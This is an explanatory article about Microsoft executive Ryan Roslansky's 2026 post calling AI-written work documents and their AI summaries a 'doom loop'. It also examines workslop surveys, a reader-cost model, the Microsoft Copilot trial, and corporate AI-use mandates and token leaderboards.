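# The Microsoft executive who called AI slop at work a "doom loop"

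## What the executive wrote and how it was reported

In August 2026 Ryan Roslansky, the Microsoft executive vice president over Office and LinkedIn, wrote a short LinkedIn post about a document someone had sent him that an AI program had plainly written. He had his own AI program summarise it, learned nothing new, and called this "a doom loop". The press quoted little more than a hundred words of the post, but the story had reached China by 1 September and was still making headlines in Britain in October. Much of the interest came from Roslansky's job, because Microsoft sells software for both writing and summarising such documents, as critics were quick to point out.

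### The terms

The programs used to write and summarize documents in this story are language models. A language model is software that uses statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text to predict what is likely to come next. It adds one small piece of text at a time until the answer is complete. The same process can expand a manager's one-line prompt into a five-page strategy paper and then condense that paper to one line for a colleague.

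Copilot is Microsoft's brand of AI assistants built on language models. For office workers, it is mainly a chat window, plus an assistant inside familiar programs, and their access depends on their licence. Imperial College London's *Copilot Chat Changes* (2026), a notice on the university's blog, says that from 15 April 2026 Microsoft would limit the assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote to people with a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Everyone else would still have the chat app and Copilot in Outlook, which can draw on the user's inbox and calendar. They could still use these tools to produce and summarise documents.

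AI slop is AI-generated content that looks competent but has little thought or substance behind it. The term caught on as a complaint about social media feeds. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, as DesignRush noted in *Microsoft Tried to Shut Down the AI 'Slop' Debate*.

Workslop is AI slop sent between colleagues. It looks like finished work but does not advance the task. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a workplace coaching company, and at Stanford University's Social Media Lab modeled the word on "slop" to describe AI-made work that "masquerades as good work". They presented it in the *Harvard Business Review* with a survey of 1,150 workers, according to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*. Roslansky used the broader and better-known term "AI slop", but he describes almost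 exactly what the researchers call workslop.

"Slop" was already a sensitive word at Microsoft. On 29 December 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an end-of-year post asking people to get beyond arguments of "slop vs sophistication". Techdirt's *Microsoft CEO Laments Criticism Of “AI Slop,” Causing The Whole Internet To* (2026) describes most of the post as unremarkable, but that line set off a wave of mockery and the nickname "Microslop". Eight months later, one of Nadella's direct reports opened a post with the phrase "AI slop", using it as a plain description.

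### The author

Press accounts of the post differ on Roslansky's job. Tbreak, a technology site, captioned a quotation from him "CEO of LinkedIn and Microsoft executive vice president". Windows Central's *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"* correctly called him LinkedIn's former chief executive. Roslansky had led LinkedIn since 2020. In April 2026 he announced, in a LinkedIn post that GeekWire quoted, that chief operating officer Daniel Shapero was taking over. Shapero reports to Roslansky, so LinkedIn was still in Roslansky's part of the company in August, though he no longer ran it from day to day.

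The other half of his job dates from June 2025, when Microsoft put him in charge of the teams behind Outlook, Word, Excel and the rest of Office. Day (2025), in *Microsoft’s LinkedIn chief to run office group in AI shakeup*, presented the move as a way to get AI tools into the company's workplace software faster. In March 2026 Rajesh Jha, who ran Microsoft's Experiences + Devices group, announced his retirement, and the memo that Microsoft (2026) published that day listed Roslansky among the executive vice presidents who would report directly to Nadella. The organisation behind Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings software, later moved under him too, according to Windows Report's *LinkedIn’s Former CEO, Ryan Roslansky, Reportedly Now Heads Microsoft Teams*, which relied on reporting by The Verge.

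By August, Roslansky was responsible for the programs in which people write, send and open documents, and he was one of five people steering Copilot, but he was not its chief. Tbreak wrote that he "oversees Microsoft Office and Copilot", but Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, also from March 2026, divides the work differently. Jacob Andreou took charge of the Copilot "experience", meaning its design, product, growth and engineering, for both consumers and businesses. Roslansky, Charles Lamanna and Perry Clarke were together to lead the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform underneath Copilot. All four sat on a Copilot leadership team with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In the later reshuffle that Windows Report described, Lamanna got a group named Copilot, Agents and Platform.

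Microsoft announced Roslansky's departure at the start of October 2026, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*. He is staying on as an adviser to Nadella until the end of the year. Roslansky said the next phase of the job would require living in Redmond, Washington, where Microsoft is based, and that his family's life was in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nadella wrote that Roslansky "leaves the organization in a strong position". Neither man mentions the slop post in the statements Millward quotes, so any link between the post and his departure would be a guess.

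### The post

Roslansky opens by claiming that AI slop "isn't happening just on social networks" but in everyday work too. The claim is more notable from him than from most people because he was responsible for LinkedIn, which had just had to deal with slop in its own feed. On 30 July, LinkedIn had given members a "Seems like AI slop" option for reporting posts and introduced a classifier, a program that sorts posts automatically, to recommend such material less often, according to an article by the Chinese technology site IT Home, in ifeng's *微软高管示警* (2026). LinkedIn had also removed a button that offered to "enhance" members' posts with AI, Windows Central noted.

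He then writes that "someone" had sent him what was "clearly an AI generated doc". He does not name the sender or say whether they worked at Microsoft. He also does not give the document's subject or explain how he knew AI had generated it.

He says in one sentence that he then read the document, realised that it was AI, had "my AI" summarise it, and ended up with "nothing that brought new thinking to the idea". So he read at least enough of it to recognise it as AI before he asked for the summary. He does not say why he wanted a summary of something he had just read. Perhaps he had stopped reading closely once he recognised the style and wanted to check that he had missed nothing. He also does not say which AI he used, though Copilot is a natural guess for a Microsoft executive.

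Windows Central reports Roslansky realising "it was AI", while Tbreak has "it was all AI". Tbreak's version is more likely to be correct because it printed a screenshot of the post. With "all" in the sentence, Roslansky is clearly complaining about a generated document, whose text comes mainly from an AI model and which the sender barely edited. Without it, a reader could think he objects to any trace of AI, even in an AI-assisted document, for which a person used AI but supplied and checked the ideas. That would be a strange position for someone in his job.

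His objection is also narrower than the word "slop" suggests. He objects that the document added nothing to an idea that was apparently already under discussion. He does not report any errors in it or call it badly written, and the same objection could apply to a document that was accurate, fluent and well organised.

Roslansky calls the whole sequence "a doom loop". Economists use the phrase for a cycle in which two weak parties drag each other down, such as shaky banks and the indebted government that has to rescue them. In his example, one AI wrote a document and another condensed it, which is not yet a cycle. It would become one if somebody used the summary in the next document, or if the sender decided that nobody reads these documents properly and put even less effort into the next one. He doesn't describe either step. Still, he plainly means that no new thinking enters when AI writes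 a document and AI then summarises it.

He then warns that if people are not careful, the result will be "a very expensive way to avoid writing and reading", and the texts will merge into "an ocean of sameness, genericness". The first complaint is about waste, because the employer pays for a tool to write the text and pays again for a tool to read it. He gives no figures for the expense. The second complaint is that documents produced this way come to resemble one another, which his anecdote cannot show because it involves only one document.

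"Let's not do that," he goes on, and ends by appealing for AI to help people do, learn and create things in ways that they then advance with their "distinct perspectives and unique experiences". This hopeful ending is close to what a Microsoft executive might say at a product launch. He does not ask anyone to use AI less. He also does not mention Microsoft or Copilot in the text that the two sites quote, and that omission annoyed his critics more than anything he wrote. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, liked the post.

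### Headlines and retellings

The Windows Central headline has Roslansky bemoaning "employees" who send him AI slop, and the title under which the same article appeared in news listings had him begging employees to stop. The post supports neither version. He wrote "someone", which could be an employee, a fellow executive, a supplier or a friend, and he didn't ask anyone to stop. Employees are a fair guess, since much of what an executive reads comes from subordinates. But the post describes his puzzlement at an exchange he took part in himself, and the headline presents it as a boss telling off his staff.

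The article beneath it is an opinion piece by Jez Corden, the site's executive editor, and quotes the post at length, so anyone who read it through could see the difference. Corden also changes the meaning of "doom loop", which is harder to spot. He takes it to refer to model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained repeatedly on AI output, and writes of the "data 'doom loop' Roslansky spoke of here". Roslansky was describing a loop that runs through people's inboxes, and he did not mention training data. That loop would be just as tiresome if every model had been trained only on human writing.

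Tbreak kept closer to the text and pointed out that Roslansky had not called for employees to stop using AI. Tbreak dates the post to 31 August, but Windows Central says only that he posted it "recently", so the post can be safely dated only to August 2026.

Chinese outlets picked up the story on 1 September. The IT Home article, which dates Windows Central's piece to the same day, appeared on the news portal ifeng shortly after 11 a.m. local time. That afternoon, Sina carried a report from Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times*, titled *微软副总裁公开批评职场“AI垃圾”引发恶性循环* (2026) ("Microsoft vice president publicly criticises workplace 'AI garbage' for setting off a vicious circle"). Both reports credited Windows Central, so neither is independent confirmation.

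IT Home credited Roslansky with the opinion that generative AI can speed up first drafts and summaries but cannot guarantee accuracy, sound logic or fresh insight. That opinion does not appear in the post as Windows Central and Tbreak quote it. IT Home also described the loop as AI generating, AI reading and AI summarising, which leaves out Roslansky's own reading, the only step he had performed himself. A day later, the gaming site 3DM published *把AI塞满Windows！微软高管终于反思了* (roughly, "Stuffing Windows full of AI! Microsoft executive finally reflects"), by a writer with the pen name 黑白 (2026). In that article, too, Roslansky receives the document, sees that it is AI and goes straight to the summary without reading it. 黑白 translated "doom loop" as 死循环, a programming term for an infinite loop, and pointed out the irony of hearing this from a company that had put Copilot into nearly all its products.

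By 19 October, when IBTimes UK published *Tech Bosses Reportedly Realise AI Budgets Simply Fund Workers Churning Out Work* (2026), the coverage had turned one executive into "Tech Bosses" and one document into the output of whole workforces. The article's picture caption included the phrase "warning from Microsoft". Roslansky had posted about something that happened to him, and by then he had already announced that he was leaving.

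In September 2026, Landymore (2026) reported on a different "doom loop" in *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*. Court papers showed that Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, had used the phrase for AI products that undermine the news publishers whose articles they depend on.

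## What a generated document saves its sender and costs its reader

The loop Roslansky described starts when a sender has AI write a document. He didn't say how long the sender spent on it, but anyone can get five pages out of a chatbot in a few minutes, and most people would need an afternoon to write them. The reader receives a document of the usual length and has to work out what, if anything, the sender meant by it. Their employer gains only if the sender saves more time than the reader loses, and researchers have measured the time AI saves its users much better than the time it takes from their readers.

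### Three features of slop

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) say that most AI slop shares three features: superficial competence, asymmetric effort and mass producibility. They treat the list as a family resemblance, so a piece of slop can lack one of the three, and they doubt that anyone will draw a formal line between slop and other content.

Superficial competence means that content looks as if it took skill but has little substance or intention behind it. One of their examples is an AI-generated work memo with good grammar. The good grammar is part of the problem, because a reader can give up on a badly written memo after a paragraph but needs longer to dismiss a fluent one with headings and a tidy table.

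Asymmetric effort means that a short prompt produced something that would have taken real work without AI. Kommers and colleagues allow that slop can involve some effort, such as trying several prompts, but they are comparing the work of making something with AI to the work of making it without. Office workers complain more about the gap between the sender's effort and their own. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to whoever received the result. Recipients had to verify claims, cut through padding, or redo work that they could have asked an AI to do themselves. One respondent objected to colleagues who cause "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another had already tried AI before asking a coworker a question, so the AI answer the coworker sent back was no help.

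Mass producibility fits social media better than it fits Roslansky's inbox, since his document may have had an audience of one. It still matters at work, because a tool that writes one report in two minutes can write thirty in an hour, and an email goes to forty people as easily as to one. Kommers and colleagues, who want researchers to take slop seriously and not only condemn it, suggest that employees can use it for "an interminable stream of banal deliverables" when they don't believe the work matters. They have a point. If a weekly report is a formality that nobody opens, generating it saves the writer's time and costs no reader anything. (A manager might then ask why the report exists.)

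### A simple cost model

One line of arithmetic can hold both sides. Let S be the minutes the sender saves by using AI, c the extra minutes each reader spends because AI wrote the document, and n the number of readers. Then:

net minutes gained = S − (c × n)

The organisation breaks even when the number of readers equals the time the sender saves divided by the extra time each reader spends. Suppose a manager saves 90 minutes by having AI write a project update, and each reader spends 15 extra minutes hunting for the decision buried in it. With one reader, the organisation is 75 minutes ahead. With six it breaks even, and with seven it is 15 minutes behind. If the manager sends the update to a department of 20, the readers lose 300 minutes and the organisation is three and a half hours behind, although the manager is still 90 minutes ahead. Economists call the readers' lost time an externality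 because it falls on people other than the one who made the decision, and people are not good at counting losses they don't bear themselves.

The break-even point moves a great deal with the assumptions. This table gives the number of readers at which the organisation starts to lose time:

| Sender saves | 5 extra minutes per reader | 20 extra minutes per reader | 111 extra minutes per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
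| 30 minutes | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 minutes | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 49 | 13 | 3 |

The estimates of 20 and 111 minutes both come from the workslop survey discussed below. A company that believes the 111-minute figure should worry about nearly every generated document, but at 20 minutes the main concern is documents sent to many people.

An executive vice president's time costs a company more than an analyst's, so slop sent up the hierarchy costs the most per minute of reading. To compare the time saved and lost in money, the company would multiply each person's minutes by their rate of pay. If the readers earn three times what the sender earns, the break-even point in the 90-minute example falls from six readers to two.

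In the model, c can also be negative, which is the best case for an AI-assisted document. Someone who writes badly, or in a second language, may send a much clearer document with AI's help than without it. Every reader then saves time, as the sender does, and the total saving grows with the number of readers.

However, AI saves no time on a document that the sender would not otherwise have written. The organisation spends extra time on prompting and reading, and gets back only whatever the document is worth. This is likely to happen more often as documents become easier to produce and people send more of them. A survey of how much time senders think AI saved them would miss this, because many would compare the generated report with writing one by hand rather than with not writing one at all.

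The model also leaves out errors. One wrong figure that a reader fails to notice and copies into a budget can do more harm than all the time spent reading. Nor does the model include what the sender would have learned by writing, which is close to what Roslansky missed in his document. Readers can reduce c by having AI summarise the document, as he did, if they can accept losing what the summary omits.

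### Effort as a signal

Before AI could write, readers knew that somebody had spent time on any document they received. Five pages about a particular problem meant that the writer had thought about it for at least an afternoon, which gave the reader a reason to spend 20 minutes reading them.

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets, and it depends on the signal taking some people more effort than others. Suppose someone who has thought a proposal through can write it up in two hours, while someone who hasn't would need eight, because they would have to do the thinking first. Each would spend about four hours at most to get a hearing from the boss. The prepared person writes the paper and the unprepared one doesn't, so the boss can take a well-tailored paper as a sign of thought without checking. If AI cuts both times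 to five minutes, both people send papers that look alike, and the boss can no longer tell from receiving one whether its sender has thought the proposal through.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) observed something similar on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short cover letter. Their data cover about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted from January 2021 to July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

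Galdin and Silbert used the site's click records to measure effort as the time between an applicant opening a job post and applying. They had a language model score each letter on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job and avoided boilerplate. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if more than 96% of it matched another letter by the same worker. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

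Before ChatGPT, employers could learn something useful from the letters. A letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on a site where the average bid was $149. Workers who spent longer wrote better letters, and this held when Galdin and Silbert compared letters by the same person. Among the workers hired, those who had put more effort into applying were more likely to complete the job well, even though half of the applicants took 42 seconds or less to read the post and apply.

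After ChatGPT, the letters' average score rose from 5.16 to 7.50 in the final months of the data, while the median time spent on a letter fell to 26 seconds. But employers now gave the letters little weight, and the same improvement in a letter was worth about $15 off the price. Scores no longer predicted which workers would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, which arrived in April 2023, applicants who spent longer tended to get lower scores, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

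The average number of applications per job also grew, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job in the earlier period and 17 in the later one. AI may not explain the whole increase, but this is what employers would see if applicants were mass-producing applications, with the number received growing much faster than the number seriously considered.

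The paper's most quoted numbers come from a simulation, not from hiring observed on the site. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data, then removed the letters, so that employers had only prices and profiles to go on. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The total economic loss was small, about 1%, and good freelancers bore most of it. Employers came out very slightly ahead because lower wages made up for weaker hires.

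*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer, also found that letters became less informative, but it found no effect on overall matching rates or wages. According to its conclusion, the harm could be greater where people lack other credible signals. Colleagues in an office have plenty of other signals, since they know each other's record and a puzzled reader can ask the sender what a paragraph means.

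Still, the problem is worse for a strategy paper in an office than for a cover letter on Freelancer. The employer on Freelancer wants working code and uses the letter only as a clue to who can write it, while a company often wants a document for the thinking in it. When the document's existence is no longer evidence that somebody did that thinking, the reader has to check the thinking directly, which accounts for the extra minutes in the cost model.

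Some senders have reacted by faking the lost evidence. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes a worker, new to administrative duties after a manual job, who edited AI-generated reports before passing them to colleagues and added a grammatical error. Making AI text pass for ordinary human writing took a good deal of work, including looking for the habits that give AI away. One interviewee concluded that they "ought to just skip the middleman". Disguising the text reduces the effort the sender saves without helping the reader.

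### The workslop survey

The best-known figures on what readers lose come from a survey that BetterUp and Stanford published along with the word "workslop". BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 1,150 full-time US desk workers answered the survey online in August and September 2025. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they reported losing an average of one hour and 56 minutes to each case. The researchers used the time estimates and the respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month, and from that estimated $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

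The published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the overall findings. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the sample as 1,004 in its text and 1,150 under its chart, and the time per case as one hour and 51 minutes. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) puts the share of workers receiving workslop at 41%. The figures probably differ because the survey was still running. Nolan (2025) called it "recent and ongoing" in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*

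Respondents said that 40% of the workslop they received came from colleagues at their own level, 18% from people who reported to them and 16% from managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Managers were more likely than other staff to have received some (54% against 38.5%), as one would expect, since much of their job is reading what others send. And 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop, so many of the people who complain about it probably send it too.

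In BetterUp's breakdown, 54% of recipients thought the sender less creative than before, 50% less capable and 49% less reliable. Smaller shares thought the sender less trustworthy (42%) and less intelligent (37%), and 32% did not want to work with that person again. About a third had told teammates or supervisors about an incident, according to The Decoder.

Readers who lose trust in a sender spend longer on everything that person writes, including the document the sender spent two days on. A respondent in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* promised to "be on guard for any future work from that person". A sender who saves an hour today may add ten minutes of reading time to each of the next twenty things they send. Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport described a broader version of this idea, "knowledge decay", in the *Harvard Business Review* in June 2026, in which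 employees gradually stop trusting their company's documents altogether. The Next Web pointed out that no controlled study has tested it.

The trust percentages may partly reflect opinions that respondents held before they received the work, though. BetterUp asked people to think of a bad piece of work and then rate its sender, and a reader who already thinks little of a colleague will be quicker to call that colleague's memo slop. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had written the work, and readers sometimes guess wrong.

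### Checking the $9 million

According to BetterUp's notes, the $186 monthly cost applies only to employees who receive workslop, about 40% of staff in a given month. For a company of 10,000, that comes to $8.9 million a year, or $9.2 million with The Next Web's figure of 41%. Spread over the whole staff, the cost is about $75 a month each. But BetterUp's other page gives it as "$186 per month per employee", and The Decoder and others repeated that. At that rate, the company would lose $22.3 million a year, well over twice the published total.

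The $186 a month can also be used to estimate how many cases of workslop an affected worker handles. At just under two hours per case, one case a month would mean average pay of about $96 an hour. Two cases would mean about $48 an hour, or roughly $100,000 a year, which is far more plausible for American desk workers. On this estimate, an affected worker probably loses about four hours a month. But respondents also judged 15.4% of the work they receive to be workslop. If two cases make up 15.4%, a worker receives only about 13 pieces of work a month, which seems too few. Perhaps respondents counted only the cases bad enough to remember when they estimated the time, but included everything faintly sloppy when they estimated the share.

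A much bigger problem is that the $186 figure counts the full two hours spent on each case as a cost of AI. BetterUp says that dealing with a case took "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". Alex Liebscher, a senior research scientist at the company, likewise told the journalist Katie Jacobs that it took nearly two hours, some 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. On the natural reading, the recipient would have spent about an hour and a half on the work anyway, which makes sense because people usually send each other work so that somebody will do something with it.

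If AI is responsible for only 20 of the 111 minutes, the monthly cost per affected worker falls from $186 to about $34, and the annual cost for 10,000 staff falls from $9 million to about $1.6 million. Few companies would rewrite their AI policy over that amount, which is around $13 a month per employee.

Even the smaller figure, 20 minutes, counts only the readers' time. In the cost model, if a document has one reader, the company gains time whenever the sender saved more than 20 minutes, even if the document was slop that annoyed the reader. If the sender saved 90 minutes, the company loses time only when there are five or more readers. BetterUp's sentence could also mean that the recipient took 20 minutes longer to fix the work than the sender would have needed to do it properly. In that case the company loses at least 20 minutes even with one reader. Liebscher's wording favours the first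 meaning, but a typical case doesn't waste two hours under either.

BetterUp calls its total "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out turnover and damaged relationships. But it also leaves out the senders' savings, so the net cost could be higher or lower than the total.

The survey can't fairly weigh the benefits of AI-written documents against their burdens, because the researchers asked only about work that looks good but fails to advance the task. Someone who received nine clear AI-assisted summaries and one baffling slide deck would report the deck. Memory also skews the answers, since irritating things are easier to remember and few people time themselves while reading. The Next Web likewise questioned how well workers can judge the time they spend on rework. The survey does show that many people have received such work and resent it, but it can't show the average burden of AI-written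 documents.

BetterUp, which sponsored the survey, sells coaching to companies, and its summary of the findings ends with an invitation to buy some. BetterUp attributes workslop to badly led organisations, including those that urge staff to use AI without explaining why, and reports that trust within a team cuts workslop by 61%. It also says that it can develop trust and confidence. Stanford's involvement is some reassurance about the survey, and nothing suggests that anyone invented a number. But BetterUp had a commercial reason to choose the two-hour figure over the 20-minute one for its infographic.

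The same partners have since widened the survey. BetterUp's *Workslop*, written for Canadian employers, draws on responses from nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK between September 2025 and March 2026. Among the Canadians, 44% had received workslop from a colleague in the past month and 55% admitted to sending it. Each case again took up about two hours, and the annual cost for 10,000 people was over 12 million Canadian dollars, close to the American figure after conversion. Recipients' views of senders hardly changed, and 42% again found them less trustworthy. The two samples may overlap, since the new fieldwork began in the month the original survey ended, and the method has the same weaknesses. The new results suggest that Canadian workers share the complaint, and that it had not faded by the spring of 2026.

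The Canadian page also includes a figure for time saved, but doesn't compare it with the others. In BetterUp's latest survey of leaders, 84% said that AI saves them time, 6.5 hours a week on average. Workslop takes up about four hours of an affected worker's time a *month*. These are different groups of people, and both figures rely on their memory, but if one believes the reported losses, it seems only fair to believe the reported savings too.

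### What the Copilot trial measured

Better evidence on savings comes from a randomised trial of Roslansky's own products. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft worked with 66 big firms that each gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to some of their office workers, chosen at random, and withheld it from others. The trial covered 7,137 people and ran for six months at each firm. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups using Microsoft's software records of when people opened emails, edited documents and attended meetings, so the results didn't depend on anyone's memory. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft and the fourth was at Harvard Business School.

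The clearest effect was on email, which had been taking workers 11.7 hours a week. Those who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less on it, an average that includes people who barely used the tool. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They answered about as many conversations as before.

Part of that saving may come from the way the researchers measured time spent on email. They counted it in sessions, and a session ended only after 15 minutes without another opened email. A worker who checked the inbox in two blocks a day instead of ten short visits would appear to spend less time on it, even if the reading took just as long. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial, measured reading time directly and found that people who used Copilot about weekly saved 31 minutes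 a week. Copilot users did gain almost four hours a week in longer stretches without email, and fewer interruptions are worth having, but this doesn't mean they had four hours less work to do.

Results for documents were much weaker. Regular users finished documents about 5% sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. For documents that a colleague had also edited, the gain was 25%, or about three days. Neither time spent in Word nor the number of documents people completed changed significantly. So the trial offers little support for the idea that offices are overwhelmed by generated reports, at least in Copilot's first year.

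The earlier analysis, which covered about 6,000 workers at 56 firms, gave weak evidence for something closer to that picture. Workers with a Copilot licence started 4.6% more Word documents than the others. Documents took less time on average mainly because people produced more quick ones, while the number that took over a week stayed the same. This is what we would expect if AI adds short, easy documents without affecting the hard ones. But the later analysis, which instead counted finished documents among regular Word users, found an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

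Dillon and colleagues never saw the content of anyone's work, so they couldn't tell whether the documents were any good. A thoughtful proposal and a page of slop would look the same in their data if both took equally long to finish.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting costs to readers. Typically, only about 12% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot, so most of what people received came from colleagues without it. If Copilot users had begun to send longer emails, people in the comparison group would have spent more time reading them, while Copilot users could have had them summarised. That would have widened the gap between the groups, and the researchers would have counted the comparison group's extra reading as a benefit of Copilot. With so few users, this can't have distorted the results much in 2024, but it could in a company where everyone has the tool.

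Use has spread since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026 about 55% of American workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, such as writing or searching for technical help. Of those who had used it in the past week, a quarter said it saved them under an hour and 31% said one to two hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults that summer, found that the savings were very uneven. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved, and savings rose with income and seniority.

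These are users' own estimates, as the workslop figures are readers' own estimates, and neither survey subtracts time spent by the people who receive the work. A worker who saves eight hours a week by generating reports gives the same answer as one who saves eight hours by cleaning up spreadsheets, even though only the reports give colleagues more to read.

Developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed 26% more tasks in a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues that Dillon and colleagues cite. But a count of completed tasks similarly leaves out the time other people spend reviewing the code, and it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the result. A count of finished strategy papers would also leave out the time people spend reading them and deciding what to do.

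## How Microsoft pushed its employees to use AI, then to spend less on it

A worker may send a document nobody wants just to be seen using AI. For example, if a manager has to report in each annual review how well the employee has taken to AI, someone who has done good work all year without it might spend ten minutes generating a weekly market summary and emailing it to everyone. The manager sees someone using AI, and the colleagues get a summary they didn't ask for. If they use AI to condense it, they look like keen users too.

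Many people send AI-generated documents without such encouragement, because AI saves them time and leaves the extra work to their readers. So a company's rules can increase the number of generated documents without being the main reason for them. Microsoft is a good place to look for this effect because it pressed some of its staff to use AI in 2025. By the summer of 2026, it was telling them to watch how much they spent on it.

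### The 2025 memo

In June 2025 Business Insider reported on an email to managers from Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division, which makes tools for programmers. She wrote that using AI was "no longer optional" and was "core to every role and every level". She also told managers to include AI use in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact" (HR Grapevine, 2025).

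That wording leaves much to the manager, who could give full credit to someone who used AI only twice in a year, but to great effect. Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, describes the instruction as covering time spent with AI tools, which would be far easier to game because anyone can leave a chat window open. The quoted wording is the safer guide to the instruction. Business Insider also reported that Microsoft was considering a formal measure of AI use for reviews in its next financial year.

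People familiar with the policy told Business Insider that it was partly a response to slow uptake of AI tools, including Copilot, inside the company. If so, Microsoft was using performance reviews to get its staff to use its own product. Liuson wrote about every role and every level, but she was writing for one division and had no authority over the Office teams that Roslansky took over that same month.

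Personnel specialists had doubts at the time about forcing employees to use AI. Raoul-Gabriel Urma, who runs the training company Cambridge Spark, told UNLEASH (2025) that requiring people to use AI without training them was "a fast track to failure". Jemma Fairclough-Haynes, who runs an employment law firm, thought people generally respond better to rewards than to punishment. Amazon tried something closer to a reward, but that caused different problems.

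### Amazon's leaderboard

AI companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, units of text usually a little shorter than a word. Employers can easily see who is using AI by counting tokens. Tokenmaxxing means using as much AI as possible to earn rewards or admiration. The word follows the pattern of "gymmaxxing" and "looksmaxxing" (听雨, 2026, *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负*, roughly "Microsoft calls a halt to tokenmaxxing! Strict budgets, and overspending is your problem").

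By March 2026 employees at Meta and OpenAI were competing on internal leaderboards. One OpenAI employee used 210 billion tokens in a week. Meta staff built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Meta also counted AI use in performance reviews, according to 听雨, but the fact that staff built the leaderboard themselves suggests that some people simply enjoyed the contest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said in March that he would be deeply worried if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

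Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on how much they used Kiro, the company's AI platform for software development. At first, a high score probably means that an employee has found real work for AI, because people tend to use it more when they find it useful. The company wants more of that work but can't easily measure it, so it ranks people by usage.

Once the ranking matters, an employee can climb it by finding more useful work for the AI, but that takes thought. It is easier to spend about a minute setting an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, to do something pointless. Suppose one engineer uses 10 million tokens a week on useful work. A second does half as much useful work with 5 million, then uses another 45 million by having an agent rewrite the same documentation every night. The second engineer's count is five times the first's, so if the first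 engineer notices, the sensible response is to leave an agent running overnight too.

By then managers can't tell from the score who is doing useful work. They may be worse informed than before they had a score, because rising total usage looks like a successful rollout. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to raise it directly.

At Amazon, some employees gave agents unnecessary or nearly worthless tasks to raise their usage. Token consumption rose, but the amount of code did not rise with it. Amazon closed the leaderboard at the end of May, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked employees not to use AI for its own sake. It is unclear how much of the usage was waste. The gap between tokens and code does not prove cheating, since an honest engineer can use many tokens on an approach that fails.

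Liuson's memo relied on managers' judgement, which is harder to game than a leaderboard because managers can look at the work. But a manager who has fifteen reviews to write and access to a usage dashboard may well judge employees by the dashboard instead.

### Microsoft's token budgets

On a podcast in June 2026, Nadella said that Microsoft had many tokenmaxxers and that he was one. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* (Okemwa, 2026) quotes him in its headline: "I'm a tokenmaxxer too, it's addictive." His rule was that the productivity gained from extra tokens has to match their cost. He added that not every question warrants the most expensive model, and that running more agents for longer doesn't guarantee a better result.

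The rule makes economic sense, but somebody has to estimate the extra productivity. That is harder for a strategy paper than for code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works.

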